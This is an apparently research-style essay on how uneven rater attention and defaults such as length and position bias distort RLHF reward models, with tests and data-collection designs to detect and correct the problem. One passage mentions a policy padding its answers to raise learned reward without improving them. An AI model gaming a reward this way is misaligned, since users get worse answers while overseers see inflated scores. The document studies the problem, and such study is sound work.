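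A rater's expectation about trivial prompts can also affect the rewards learned for serious ones. Suppose half the comparisons are greetings with stakes of 0.5 and half are drug questions with stakes of 3. In each, the rater thinks the longer answer has a 60% chance of being better, and λ is 1. She picks the longer greeting 91% of the time and the longer drug answer 61% of the time, or 76% overall. A reward model with a single weight for length and no other features would fit that overall rate by giving the longer answer an advantage of 1.15. The true average advantage is 0.1 for the greetings and 0.6 for the drug answers, so the model overvalues length in both.

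If the rater is right that long answers are better 60% of the time, her expectation is useful evidence, and a learner that knew nothing else about two answers should prefer the long one. This justifies the direction of the learned preference but not its size. Her expectation was accurate for answers whose writers wrote more because they had more to say, but the connection between length and quality may not hold once training begins. A policy that receives reward for length can pad its answers, which increases the learned reward without making the answers any better.

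The rater's expectation could also be wrong from the start. The default depends on what she believes, so η at s = 1 would still be 0.93 if long answers were in fact better only half the time. She would then pick the long answer in about 68% of comparisons, and the learner would record a preference for length even though long answers were no better on average.

### Errors that looked like a dislike of risk

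Economists have met a similar problem in research on risk. Studies of a representative sample of Germans, Chilean high school graduates and trainee truck drivers found that people with lower scores on cognitive tests were more risk-averse. In 2013, Andersson, Holm and colleagues argued in *Risk aversion relates to cognitive ability* that such findings might reflect mistakes rather than preferences.

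The usual test of risk aversion is a list of choices between a safer lottery and a riskier one whose top prize rises from row to row. The more often a person picks the safer lottery, the more risk-averse researchers take her to be. In the first of two lists that Andersson and colleagues used, someone who cares only about the average payoff should pick the safer lottery in the first two rows and the riskier one in the other eight. If she picks at random in a fraction e of the rows, she makes 2 + 3e safe choices on average, because eight rows allow a mistaken safe choice and only two allow a mistaken risky one. Her mistakes therefore make her look risk-averse when she isn't.

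The second list moves the correct switching point further down. A moderately cautious person might have good reason to make seven safe choices out of ten. If she picked at random in a fraction e of the rows, she would average 7 − 2e safe choices, so her mistakes would make her look bolder than she is.

Andersson and colleagues gave these lists to adults from the general Danish population, who also solved pattern puzzles as a test of cognitive ability. People with higher scores made fewer safe choices among the 1,756 who completed the first list (a correlation of −0.07), but more safe choices among the 1,142 who completed the second (0.11). The signs were also opposite among the 905 people who completed both. The correlations are small, but a stable link between ability and taste for risk would have the same sign on both lists.

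They also fitted a model to the combined data from both lists. With the same amount of noise for everyone, higher ability went with slightly less risk aversion. When the noise could vary with ability, this link halved and was no longer statistically significant, while higher ability clearly went with less noise. The original link was only weakly significant in the combined data, so the change of sign between the lists is more convincing evidence.

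The mistakes in this model are random. They lean in one direction because of how the list is laid out, not because people believe the safer lottery is better. But Andersson and colleagues also say that earlier results are consistent with people switching near the middle of whatever list they see. Someone who switched there because she expected the list to be balanced would have a default in the same sense as the rater who expects long answers to be better.

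People with lower cognitive ability are less likely to own shares. If this is because they dislike risk, there is little reason to change their minds, but if they are making mistakes, clearer financial products or better education might help them. An automated adviser that learned their apparent dislike of risk would keep steering them away from investments they might want if they understood them better.

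### When a default is a real preference

Some people like familiar things for their own sake. A reader may enjoy a confident tone, or prefer a standard layout because she can find what she needs quickly. These are real benefits that belong in the reward, but removing every effect of length, tone and format from the learned reward would remove them too.

The two are easy to tell apart in the car example, because a difference between the two money weights can only come from inattention. But no theory fixes how much a confident tone should be worth compared with a correct fact. Turlo and colleagues also describe a result by Joo that makes the problem harder. For any payoffs, any positive cost of information and any P0 that gives every option some chance, some prior beliefs would lead an inattentive person to choose according to that P0. Prior expectations can therefore explain any such default.

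A sensible test is to ask what the person would choose if she already knew everything relevant about both options. A rater who picks confident answers because she expects them to be correct would stop caring about confidence once she knew both answers were correct, while a rater who likes the tone would still pick the confident answer. Xing defines the target of reward learning roughly this way, as the judgement a person would make after processing all the relevant information, but adds that the person should apply the criterion the developer intends. By that definition, even a rater's real taste for a confident tone may not count, for example if the developer wants answers that suit a particular user who finds that tone grating.

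A default that grows as the stakes fall isn't necessarily an expectation. Even a fixed taste can produce this pattern, because it also affects whether a person bothers to look. Suppose a rater gets 0.2 of extra value from a familiar layout and has no idea which answer is otherwise better. With λ = 1, the familiar layout adds 0.24 to the log odds of her choice when the answers differ in quality by 3, and 1.01 when they differ by 1. When the difference is less than about 0.65, she always picks the familiar layout without reading further. A learner with the correct β would therefore detect a real taste but overestimate it fivefold when the difference in quality is 1.

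## Testing a comparison dataset for the bias

A developer who suspects that raters skimmed some comparisons and studied others can look for evidence in the labels. The easiest test only regroups existing labels. Others need extra labels, either from showing the same pair in both orders or from collecting enough overlapping comparisons to check against one another. A failed test shows that the uniform Boltzmann model is wrong somewhere, but rarely that uneven attention is the reason.

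### Splitting the labels by stakes

The developer needs a measure of stakes that doesn't depend on how raters chose. Someone could sort the prompts into greetings, drug questions and so on before anyone looks at the labels. Sorting them afterwards is risky because prompts on which raters agreed may look more important.

Next, the developer fits a Bradley-Terry reward model to part of the data and uses it to predict the gap g for each remaining comparison. The developer then runs a logistic regression within each stakes group to estimate the slope c in ℓ = c × g. If the model is right, c is 1 in every group. A slope above 1 means raters' choices were more one-sided than the model predicted, and a slope below 1 means they were closer to even.

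The earlier rater, with a β of 0.5 for greetings and 2 for drug questions, picks the better greeting 62% of the time and the better drug answer 88% of the time when the true gap is 1. If the better answer is always the clearer one and the two groups are equally large, a reward model with one weight for clarity predicts that the rater will choose the clearer answer 75% of the time in both groups. That matches the overall rate, so the model looks perfectly calibrated on the whole dataset. Splitting the data by group gives slopes of 0.45 for greetings and 1.81 for drug questions.

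But the same slopes would appear if β were the same in both groups and a clearer drug answer were worth four times as much as a clearer greeting. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026) make this point in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* about a model in which each prompt has its own noise scale, the reciprocal of β. Bad choices have more serious consequences on high-stakes prompts, so reward gaps should often be larger there however much attention raters pay.

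Comparing several features narrows the possible explanations a little. A change in β alone multiplies every weight by the same factor. If accuracy counted four times as much in drug questions but warmth counted the same, β couldn't be the whole explanation. If every weight rose fourfold, a change in β would be the simplest explanation, but every quality might actually matter four times as much when someone's health is at risk.

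Equal slopes are also inconclusive. If a rater has a fixed capacity for each comparison, her β falls as the gaps grow, so her choices could be equally one-sided in both groups even though her β differed fourfold. A large neural network can also obscure the difference, because it takes the prompt as input and can learn to stretch the gaps for drug questions and shrink them for greetings. The learned reward would then already contain the variation in β, and the slopes would be close to 1 in both groups. A simple model with shared weights is therefore more useful for this test than the network the developer plans to deploy.

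The ambiguity is less severe when the same items appear in several kinds of comparison. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) used data from Chatbot Arena, where each language model is compared with both close relatives and unrelated models. They labelled each pair by how closely the two models were related before using any votes, then gave each kind of relation its own multiplier on the gap between the models' scores. Votes on pairs of unrelated models largely determine the scores, so the multiplier measures how one-sided the votes on related pairs are compared with what those scores imply. As a check, they also estimated a multiplier for unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other. There was no obvious reason for these pairs to differ from other unrelated pairs, and their multiplier was 0.99.

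A developer can't copy this design directly to compare greetings with drug questions. Even if the same two models respond to both, the gap in quality between their greetings may not equal the gap between their drug answers.

### Swapping the order and showing identical answers

A response's position on the screen has no value to the user, so any effect of position on the choice belongs in the default term, η. If the developer randomized the order and recorded it, checking for this effect only requires adding a constant to the regression for the option shown first. Bakshi and colleagues included this constant when they analysed 30,168 human judgements from the MultiPref dataset.

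An average can hide these effects. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) reports that when the order was random, people chose the second of two responses almost exactly half the time, while one language model used as a judge chose it more than 60% of the time. The even split among people rules out a general habit of picking one side, but they could still have leaned towards the first response on some pairs and the second on others.

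*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a pattern like this in a language model judge, GPT-4.1-mini. The judge chose the response shown first in most of its verdicts on 17 of 29 questions, which is not significantly more than half. Yet 24 of the 29 questions showed significant position bias when tested individually.

To find such effects, the developer has to show raters the same pair in both orders. Suppose raters choose A 80% of the time when it comes first and 60% when it comes second. The log odds are 1.39 and 0.41. Position adds to the log odds in one order and subtracts the same amount in the other, so half the difference, 0.49, is the default for being shown first. Swapping the order can't separate the two parts of the average, 0.90, which are βΔ and any default that moves with the text, such as an expectation that confident answers are correct.

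The size of the position effect is worth comparing across stakes groups because rational inattention predicts that raters lean on a default more when less is at stake. The effect should therefore be larger for greetings than for drug questions. Because βΔ cancels out of the calculation, larger reward gaps in one group don't directly distort the comparison. A larger effect for greetings would be good evidence that raters rely on defaults when little is at stake, but it wouldn't show that β varies, since a rater with a constant λ would show the same difference.

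Repeating a pair with the same rater also shows how consistent she is. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later without seeing their earlier answers, and favoured the same response in 68% of 75 comparisons. If all pairs were alike and the two judgements independent, this would mean a participant picked her usual favourite 80% of the time. High consistency doesn't prove care, since a rater who always picks the longer answer never contradicts herself. Changing the order of the responses does reveal a rater who always clicks on the left, because she then picks a different response each time the order changes.

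Another option is to show annotators two copies of the same answer. The reward gap is then exactly zero, and the copies don't differ in length, tone or layout, so any systematic preference must come from position. With 400 such pairs, the share choosing the first copy has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points, which is just enough to detect a split of 55 to 45. These pairs could replace some of the check items that annotation projects already use. *DARC* (2026) describes a procedure in which about 10% of all items are attention checks or items with a known answer. If half of those were identical pairs, a dataset of 8,000 labels would contain 400. Some datasets contain identical pairs by accident, though researchers may discard them, as Bakshi and colleagues did with a large set of summaries.

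A rater who notices that two answers are identical knows that her choice doesn't matter, so she may click the nearer button even if she never does so when the answers differ. Identical pairs may therefore overstate how often raters fall back on a default in ordinary comparisons. They also can't reveal a default based on length or confidence, because both answers are equally long and equally confident.

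### Adding up log odds around a loop

Overlapping comparisons allow a stricter test. If a single reward explains the choices, the log odds of A over B equal r̂(A) − r̂(B). The log odds of A over B, B over C and C over A must then sum to zero, because each reward is added once and subtracted once. The same is true of any longer loop.

Xing also proves the converse, that if every loop sums to zero, some reward function fits all the log odds exactly. This function can be constructed by setting one item's reward to zero and adding up the log odds along a path from that item to each of the others. Two paths to the same item form a loop, and because the loop sums to zero, both paths give the same reward.

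Suppose raters choose A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and A over C 75% of the time. The log odds are 0.85, 0.85 and 1.10. Going around the loop means crossing the last comparison backwards, so the sum is

0.85 + 0.85 − 1.10 = 0.60

No single reward can produce these choices if β is constant, because the first two shares imply that raters would choose A over C about 84% of the time. Uneven attention could explain the lower observed share. For example, the true rewards could be 2, 1 and 0, with β equal to 0.85 for the first two pairs and 0.55 for A and C.

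Sampling noise could explain it too. With 100 votes on each pair, the sum has a standard error of 0.39, so 0.60 is only about 1.5 standard errors from zero. With 400 votes on each, the standard error falls to 0.19 and the same sum is about three standard errors from zero. Few datasets have that many votes on every pair, so researchers usually combine the evidence from many loops. *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model* develops a formal test of this kind, with bounds on false alarms and missed violations.

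A weaker test checks only whether the majorities are consistent. *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley-Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory* (2026) distinguishes several levels of consistency. If most raters choose A over B and B over C, weak stochastic transitivity requires only that at least half choose A over C. Strong stochastic transitivity requires A to beat C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley-Terry model implies the strong version.

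The distinction matters in Xing's three-item example, where the choices satisfy the weak condition but violate the strong one. Toyoda (2026), in *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity*, points out that failing to find a violation of the weak condition is not evidence that it holds, and constructs a test that can confirm it. Suppose each of Xing's pairs received 110 votes, split 60–40 for A over B and A over C and 88–12 for B over C. Toyoda's test would confirm weak transitivity at the 5% level, although the learned ranking is wrong.

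In RLHF data, the full cycle test also usually fails to detect the behaviour that motivates it, which is a rater skimming every pair of greetings and studying every pair of drug answers. Loops in this data usually stay within one prompt, where a rater who judges the stakes from the prompt alone has a single β, so the log odds sum to zero. The test can still detect attention that varies between pairs of responses to the same prompt.

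Many datasets have no loops. If the comparisons link all the items, the number of independent loops is the number of compared pairs minus the number of items, plus one. A prompt with two responses and one comparison therefore has none, and Khorasani and colleagues note that preference datasets often have only one comparison per prompt. For comparisons with numerical outcomes, Singh and Davidov (2026) prove in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that their test statistic is exactly zero when there are no loops. A dataset without loops passes however distorted its rewards are, as in the sparse comparisons that put B above A although A was better.

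### The test on Chatbot Arena votes

Chatbot Arena has many loops because each language model counts as one item and is compared with many others. Xing started with 57,477 votes, dropped the 31% that were ties, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 decisive votes. The largest connected group had 15,001 votes across 74 pairs of 32 models, which gives 43 independent loops.

Xing then split the log odds into the part that a single set of scores can explain and a cyclic remainder. The cyclic share is the sum of squares of the remainder divided by the sum of squares of all the log odds, with more weight on pairs that have more votes. It came to 4.2%. To see how large a cyclic share noise alone could produce, Xing simulated the votes 2,000 times from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry model, keeping the real number of votes on each pair. The simulated share averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in only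 about 0.8% of the simulations (p = 0.008).

This is reasonably strong evidence that no single set of scores generated the votes, but the loss of fit was only 0.0034 bits per comparison, even before correcting for sampling noise. No particular loop stood out. The largest triangle sum was about three standard errors from zero, which is unsurprising among so many triangles.

The result stayed significant when Xing set the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008), but it depends on how ties are treated. Counting each tie as half a win for each model raised the p-value to 0.06, and the excess was no longer significant when Xing also included sparsely compared pairs. Neither dropping ties nor counting them as half-wins is obviously right, because a voter may declare a tie after finding two answers equally good or after giving up on telling them apart. Dropping the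 second kind of tie discards evidence about attention, which is what the researcher wants to measure.

A cyclic remainder can also arise without any variation in attention, because the votes pool different people and prompts. Suppose every voter has a β of 1. On half the prompts, A's answer is better than B's by 2 and B's is better than C's by 2. On the other half, all three answers are equally good. Voters then choose A over B 69% of the time, B over C also 69%, and A over C 74%. The log odds around the loop sum to 0.55, almost as much as in the triangle that uneven attention could explain. Pooling voters with different tastes has the same effect. Singh and Davidov also find persistent cycles in the results of American professional basketball, where no rater is involved.

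Bakshi and colleagues' results are even harder to explain by attention. They used a much larger log of about 1.8 million Arena votes, with 1.14 million decisive votes in the main analysis. If the details that separate two similar models are hard to notice, then under attention theory, votes between them should be closer to even than their scores imply. The votes were more one-sided instead. The multiplier was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. For example, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 won 64.7% of its decisive votes against the 8-billion version, but their results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

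Ties also complicate this finding. Voters declared a tie in 44% of votes between two versions of a model, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Voters who didn't look closely may have called a tie, leaving mostly people who had spotted a difference to cast the decisive votes. But this can't easily explain the whole effect, because when Bakshi and colleagues counted ties as half wins, the multipliers fell to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06, still above 1.

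They favor the explanation that people comparing near-copies focus on the few details that differ, or equivalently that the noise in two similar options is correlated and partly cancels. Giving each model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics didn't remove the effect in two smaller Arena datasets. They acknowledge that they can't rule out another cause, which is that voters disagree about qualities that related models share. The Arena votes are good evidence against a single score per model but weak evidence that attention is responsible.

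### Why choices alone can't settle the question

Better statistics wouldn't remove this ambiguity. Xing proves that, without further assumptions, any proposed set of rewards can explain any set of choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Let v(A) be the proposed reward of A, and pick any β for each pair. Then set the default for that pair to

η = ℓ − β[v(A) − v(B)]

where ℓ is the observed log odds. Adding β[v(A) − v(B)] back gives ℓ exactly, so the proposed rewards reproduce every choice probability. This works even if v ranks the items in the wrong order.

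Excluding defaults helps, but less than one might hope. With η = 0, the proposed rewards fit if each pair has

β = ℓ / [v(A) − v(B)]

β can't be negative, so this value is valid whenever the option that most raters chose has the higher proposed reward. If two proposed rewards are equal, the choices between those options must split evenly. The table applies both formulas to the triangle with shares of 70%, 70% and 75%. All three sets of rewards reproduce those shares exactly.

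| Pair | Observed log odds | β if rewards are 2, 1, 0 and η = 0 | β if rewards are 10, 1, 0 and η = 0 | η if rewards are 0, 1, 2 and β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.09 | 1.85 |
| B over C | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| A over C | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.11 | 3.10 |

A developer who could rule out defaults would learn which option is better in each pair that raters compared, but not by how much. Consistent majorities would then be a better guide to the order of the options than the Bradley-Terry fit, which can contradict them. But ruling out defaults is hard to justify, because raters probably expect long and confident answers to be better.

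These results allow each pair its own β and η. A developer can draw further conclusions by restricting these parameters, for instance by assuming one β for all pairs of a given kind, as Bakshi and colleagues did with related models. Those conclusions are only as reliable as the restriction, and the developer can detect a wrong restriction from the choices only when it conflicts with the observed log odds.

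Fisher information measures how precisely data can determine an unknown number, based on how quickly the fit worsens as that number moves away from its true value. With several unknowns it becomes a matrix, whose rank is the number of independent directions in which the fit worsens. One comparison has three unknowns, η, β and Δ, but Xing shows that the matrix has a rank of at most one. The choice probability depends on the three unknowns only through η + βΔ, so the labels can determine only that sum.

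With no default, the labels determine only the product of β and the gap, not either value separately. A million labels would measure the log odds to within about 0.002, but a β of 2 and a gap of 0.5 would fit them exactly as well as a β of 0.5 and a gap of 2.

An experiment could resolve the ambiguity by providing outside evidence about the gap or the default. Even if the developer knew β exactly, they would still need more labels from less attentive raters. Near an even split, the information each label gives about the gap is proportional to β², so a label with a β of 0.5 gives a sixteenth as much as one with a β of 2. Suppose the developer knows that two responses differ by 1 and wants to identify the better one with at most a 5% chance of error. Xing's lower bound implies that this takes at least 14 labels from raters with a β of 0.5 and at least 2 from raters with a β of 2.

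## Collecting data that separate reward from attention

A developer can measure the effect of attention by changing how closely raters study a pair while keeping the pair the same. This shows whether β varies with attention, and by what factor. To find β itself and convert log odds into reward gaps, the developer also needs some pairs whose reward gap is already known.

### Changing the stakes on the same pair

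Suppose a developer offers one random group of raters 5 cents for each correct answer and another group 50 cents. Both groups see the same pairs, so the reward gap in each pair is the same. If the log odds of choosing A over B are 0.5 in the first group and 1 in the second, and no default affects the choice, then β is twice as large in the second group, although its value in either group remains unknown.

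This design is especially useful for pairs on which raters split evenly. Xing distinguishes between pairs that are hard to judge because the responses are nearly equal and pairs with a large difference that is hard to notice. If a 50–50 split becomes 75–25 when raters earn more, they had been missing a difference. If the split stays even, the responses may be equally good, or the difference may be too hard to find even for the largest bonus offered.

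With several levels of pay, the developer can also estimate what attention costs the rater. *Rational Inattention, Competitive Supply, and Psychometrics* (Caplin, Csaba and colleagues, 2018) treats accuracy like a firm's output and the bonus for a correct answer like its price. A rater improves her accuracy until further improvement would take more effort than the extra bonus is worth, so the bonus equals her marginal cost of accuracy. If her accuracy rises steadily from 60% with no bonus to 80% with a 40-cent bonus, her marginal cost averages 20 cents per additional correct answer over that range. The extra 20 percentage points therefore cost her effort worth 4 cents per comparison. In the paper's experiment, the estimated costs were highly correlated with decision time. People also spent time on the task when accuracy earned them nothing, so the developer should include a group with no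 bonus.

Few RLHF comparisons have a known correct answer, but a bonus can depend on only some of them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies a scheme in which annotators earn a bonus if they do well enough on a set of monitored questions. If the developer hides these questions among the ordinary pairs, annotators who can't tell them apart have a reason to read every pair carefully.

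A bonus changes the rater's own stakes, but in ordinary RLHF work she has to judge the user's stakes from the prompt. The developer can come closer to ordinary work by randomising the announced importance of each comparison. Before raters see a pair, the developer tells them either that the label is routine or that it will count ten times as much in training. The developer should then give the label that weight, so that the notice is true. Because the same prompts appear with both notices, larger reward gaps on important prompts can't explain a difference in log odds. Sorting existing labels by subject couldn't rule out that explanation. If the notices make no difference, however, raters may not have believed them.

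Randomising the order of the responses at the same time separates out the effect of position. Suppose raters choose A over B at these rates:

| Notice | A shown first | A shown second | Average log odds | Half the difference in log odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 73% | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Important | 89% | 87% | 2.0 | 0.1 |

Under the "important" notice, the default for being shown first falls from 0.5 to 0.1, and the average log odds rise from 0.5 to 2. If position is the only default, β is four times as high. If raters also lean towards A because it sounds confident, both averages include some of that default, and the true ratio is higher than four.

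### Pairs with a known reward gap

Suppose the developer adds pairs with a known reward gap of 1 to the greetings and to the drug questions, without telling raters which pairs they are. The raters, pay and instructions stay the same. Raters choose the better greeting 62% of the time, which is a log odds of 0.5, so β for greetings is 0.5. They choose the better drug answer 88% of the time, which is a log odds of 2, so β for drug questions is 2. For each pair whose gap is unknown, dividing the log odds by the β for its subject gives the corrected gap.

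| Unknown pair | Share choosing A | Log odds | Gap if β = 1 | Corrected gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 60% | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Drug answers | 77% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |

A learner that assumed β = 1 would conclude that the choice between the drug answers matters three times as much as the one between the greetings, when in fact it matters slightly less.

An answer key identifies only the better response in each pair, but the correction also requires the size of the reward gap between them. Researchers can set the gap themselves by inserting mistakes into a good answer and deciding in advance how much each kind of mistake should lower the reward. They can also have several experts study each pair at length and use the log odds of their choices as the gap, which amounts to setting the experts' β to 1. But if the experts are more careful with questions about drugs than with greetings,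 the corrected rewards will reflect the experts' uneven attention instead of the raters'.

The known pairs should also balance any default, so that the reply it favours is better in some pairs and worse in others. Suppose β for greetings is 0.5 and raters have a default that adds 0.9 to the log odds of choosing the long reply. They choose the long reply 80% of the time when it is better by 1 and 60% of the time when it is worse by 1. The log odds are 1.4 and 0.4, so half their sum gives the default, 0.9, and half their difference gives β, 0.5. If the long reply were better by 1 in every known pair, the developer would see only the 80% and infer a β of 1.4.

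With 400 labels on known pairs in each subject and a gap of 1, the standard error of β is about 0.10 for the greetings and 0.15 for the drug questions. So the corrected gap of 0.8 between the greetings could easily be anywhere from 0.67 to 1, and collecting more labels on the unknown pairs wouldn't narrow that range. Using known pairs with a different gap might. Labels give little information about β when the gap is very large, because almost everyone is right whether β is 2 or 3, or when it is very small, because almost everyone is guessing. Xing's formula for Fisher information implies that a label gives the most information about β when raters are right about 92% of the time, which means a gap of 4.8 if β is 0.5 and 1.2 if β is 2.

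The correction's weakest point is its assumption that known and unknown pairs are equally hard to evaluate. Pairs are probably easier to evaluate when a developer can be sure of the answer. Suppose β is 2 for the known drug pairs because the inserted mistakes are obvious, but only 1 for the unknown ones. The true gap between the unknown drug answers is then 1.2, and the corrected gap of 0.6 is further from the truth than the original estimate.

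Liu and colleagues recommend known pairs that have highly certain answers and a similar format to the ordinary pairs. In their experiments with paid participants recruited through Prolific, such pairs revealed annotators' behaviour better than traditional attention checks did. The similar format makes known pairs harder to recognise, but they are probably still easier to judge than ordinary pairs because their answers are so certain. To check whether difficulty affects β, the developer could group the known pairs by how long experts took to find the difference and estimate β for each group. If β falls sharply from the quickest group to the slowest, a single β per subject isn't enough. No known pair can represent comparisons that even experts can't judge.

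When nobody knows the right answer, a developer can still check whether annotators agree with themselves when they label the same comparison twice. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as an alternative to checks by experts. But self-consistency depends on the size of the log odds, which is the product of β and the reward gap, so it can't separate the two.

### What response times add

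Annotation software can record how long each choice took with almost no extra effort. Xing measured how much response times might add by reanalysing the tilted-bar experiment that Gabriela Tavares and co-authors ran. The 25 participants made 31,854 choices, and the experimenters set the gap between the bars at 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps. Mean response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally good to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap.

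A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap, because either bar could be the better one and participants chose the left bar about half the time at every gap size. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. Identifying one of four equally likely sizes would take 2 bits, so one response time is weak evidence, but the evidence accumulates over thousands of comparisons. Xing also found that looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, roughly the effect of one step of the gap. Gaze could therefore help to measure defaults, although people may also look longer at an option because they are about to choose it.

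Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that response times can reveal which option a person prefers even if nothing is known about the shape of the noise. In their model, random noise with an average of zero affects how much better one option seems at a given moment. The person picks the option that seems better, and the larger the momentary difference, the faster she chooses. Let p be the share of choices that go to A, let F_A(t) be the share of those choices made within time t, and define F_B(t) in the same way for B. If

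(1 − p) F_B(t) ≤ p F_A(t) for every t,

then A's average utility is at least as high as B's. In other words, A must have at least as many votes as B at every possible deadline.

The proof is short. A person chooses A within time t when the momentary difference in A's favour exceeds some threshold, and chooses B within t when the difference in B's favour exceeds the same threshold. So if A is chosen within t at least as often as B for every t, differences above any given size favour A at least as often as B, and the average difference can't favour B.

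Suppose 60 of 100 labels favour A, but after 30 seconds the count was 10 for A and 25 for B. The condition fails because B was ahead at that point. Most raters may slightly prefer A while a minority strongly prefer B, so B could have the higher average. If A had led throughout, this could not be the explanation.

The theorem doesn't use β, so it isn't affected if β differs from pair to pair. But it gives only the direction of a preference, and it assumes that quick choices reflect large differences. This assumption fails if a rater clicks on the longer greeting after two seconds because long replies are usually better. If most raters do the same, the longer greeting gets most of the choices at every deadline, and the theorem wrongly implies a preference for length.

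Response times can also rank the sizes of gaps if the noise is symmetric and larger momentary differences produce faster choices. If the better option wins with probability p, the momentary difference exceeds twice the average gap with probability 1 − p, the same as the probability that it favors the worse option. The time that corresponds to twice the average gap is therefore the (1 − p)/p quantile of the winning option's times. Suppose A beats both B and C 80% of the time, which makes this the 25% quantile. If that quantile is 40 seconds for A's wins over B and 90 seconds for its wins over C, then the average gap between A and C is smaller, so C is better than B. A reward model with a single β would assign B and C equal rewards. The ranking is valid only if time depends on the momentary difference in the same way for both comparisons.

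### When higher stakes also slow people down

Most methods for learning rewards from response times use the evidence-accumulation model, in which a rater decides once her running total of evidence reaches a in favour of either response. If a choice of A counts as +1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice divided by the average time equals Δ/a. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) uses the fact that this ratio equals Δ when a is 1.

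Response times help most when preferences are strong, as *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) also finds. With a = 1, a rater picks the better response 99.97% of the time at a gap of 4 and 99.995% of the time at a gap of 5. It would take a huge number of choices to tell these gaps apart, but the average response time falls from 0.25 to 0.20. Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, and that adding response times reduces this to polynomial growth. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) shows that choices alone don't always let a model adapt to people with unfamiliar rewards, and that adding response times removes this obstacle if a is 1/2 for everyone.

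If raters have a higher value of a for serious questions, a method that assumes the same a for every question makes a new mistake. Suppose the true gap is 1 for both greetings and drug answers, but a is 0.5 for greetings and 1 for drug answers, and the learner assumes a is always 1.

| Comparison | True gap | Gap from choices alone | Gap from choices divided by times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greetings | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
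| Drug answers | 1 | 1 | 1 |

From choices alone, the drug answers seem to matter twice as much as the greetings, but once the learner divides by time, they seem to matter half as much. The choices give aΔ and the ratio gives Δ/a, where Δ is the reward gap and a is the rater's caution. Multiplying the two estimates and taking the square root removes a and gives a gap of 1 in both subjects. So in this model, choices and times together can separate the reward gap from caution.

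But they can't distinguish a small gap from a large one that is hard to see. If a dangerous mistake is so subtle that evidence accumulates at a quarter of the usual rate, a gap of 1 produces exactly the same choices and response times as an obvious gap of 0.25. Only known pairs of similar difficulty, or raters with better tools, could reveal the difference.

The calculation also needs the time spent deciding, excluding the time spent reading. Sawarni and colleagues note that reading time may depend on the text in language tasks. Their method tolerates small errors in the reading time, but reading two long answers could take minutes and deciding between them only seconds.

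A long response time can be a sign of care or of difficulty, and evidence from outside the laboratory suggests that both effects operate at once. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (2022) finds that chess players with more time left decide more slowly and make better moves for a given decision time. Yet slower moves are worse on average, because players also take longer over harder positions. According to *Stochastic Choice and Optimal Sequential Sampling* (2015), slower choices are usually less accurate than faster ones in experiments too, but more accurate when people have an incentive to be fast.

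Comparing times only within similar groups avoids some of this confusion. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) sorts the comparisons in each group, such as one annotator's labels, from fastest to slowest, and trains the reward model to give faster choices larger reward gaps. In simulations, this matched the Bradley-Terry model with 61–83% of the data. A developer could group comparisons by stakes as well as by annotator. But the order within a group would be the same if every gap in it were four times as large, so these rankings don't put greetings and drug answers on a common scale.

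The randomised notices could help here. If raters take longer over the same pair when a notice marks it as important, the reward gap can't explain the extra time, which therefore measures the change in effort.

### More labels or better-studied labels

By Xing's bound, identifying the better of two responses with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least

n = 1.62 / [βδ tanh(βδ/2)]

labels, where δ is the size of the gap. At a gap of 1, cutting β from 1 to 0.25 raises this minimum from about 4 labels to about 52. The numbers needed in practice are higher. Taking the majority vote, which is the best rule here, requires 11 labels with a β of 1 and about 175 with a β of 0.25.

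Asking raters to study each pair for longer may yield more information per hour than collecting more labels. For close pairs, a label with twice the β is worth four ordinary ones. In the evidence-accumulation model, doubling β also takes four times as much deliberation, so the two approaches would be equally efficient if raters spent all their time deliberating. But raters also have to read the responses for every new label. If reading takes two minutes and deliberation takes one minute at β = 1, a rater can produce 20 labels an hour. At β = 2 she can produce only 10, but those 10 contain twice as much information as the 20.

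Paying bonuses to increase attention may be less cost-effective. In Dean and Neligh's ball-counting experiment, a 19-fold increase in the reward for a correct answer yielded only about 2.4 times as much information per answer, by Xing's measure. If rewards were the only expense, one answer at the high reward would have cost as much as over 20 at the low reward. With a fixed wage worth 100 points per question, however, the high reward would have raised the total cost by only about two thirds, and the extra information would have been worth the money.

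Choosing pairs cleverly doesn't compensate for low attention. Suppose a developer wants to identify the right reward function among 1,000 equally likely candidates, and no gap exceeds 1. Another of Xing's bounds implies that reaching a 5% error rate takes at least 13 labels with a β of 1 and 189 with a β of 0.25, even if the developer chooses each pair using all the earlier answers.

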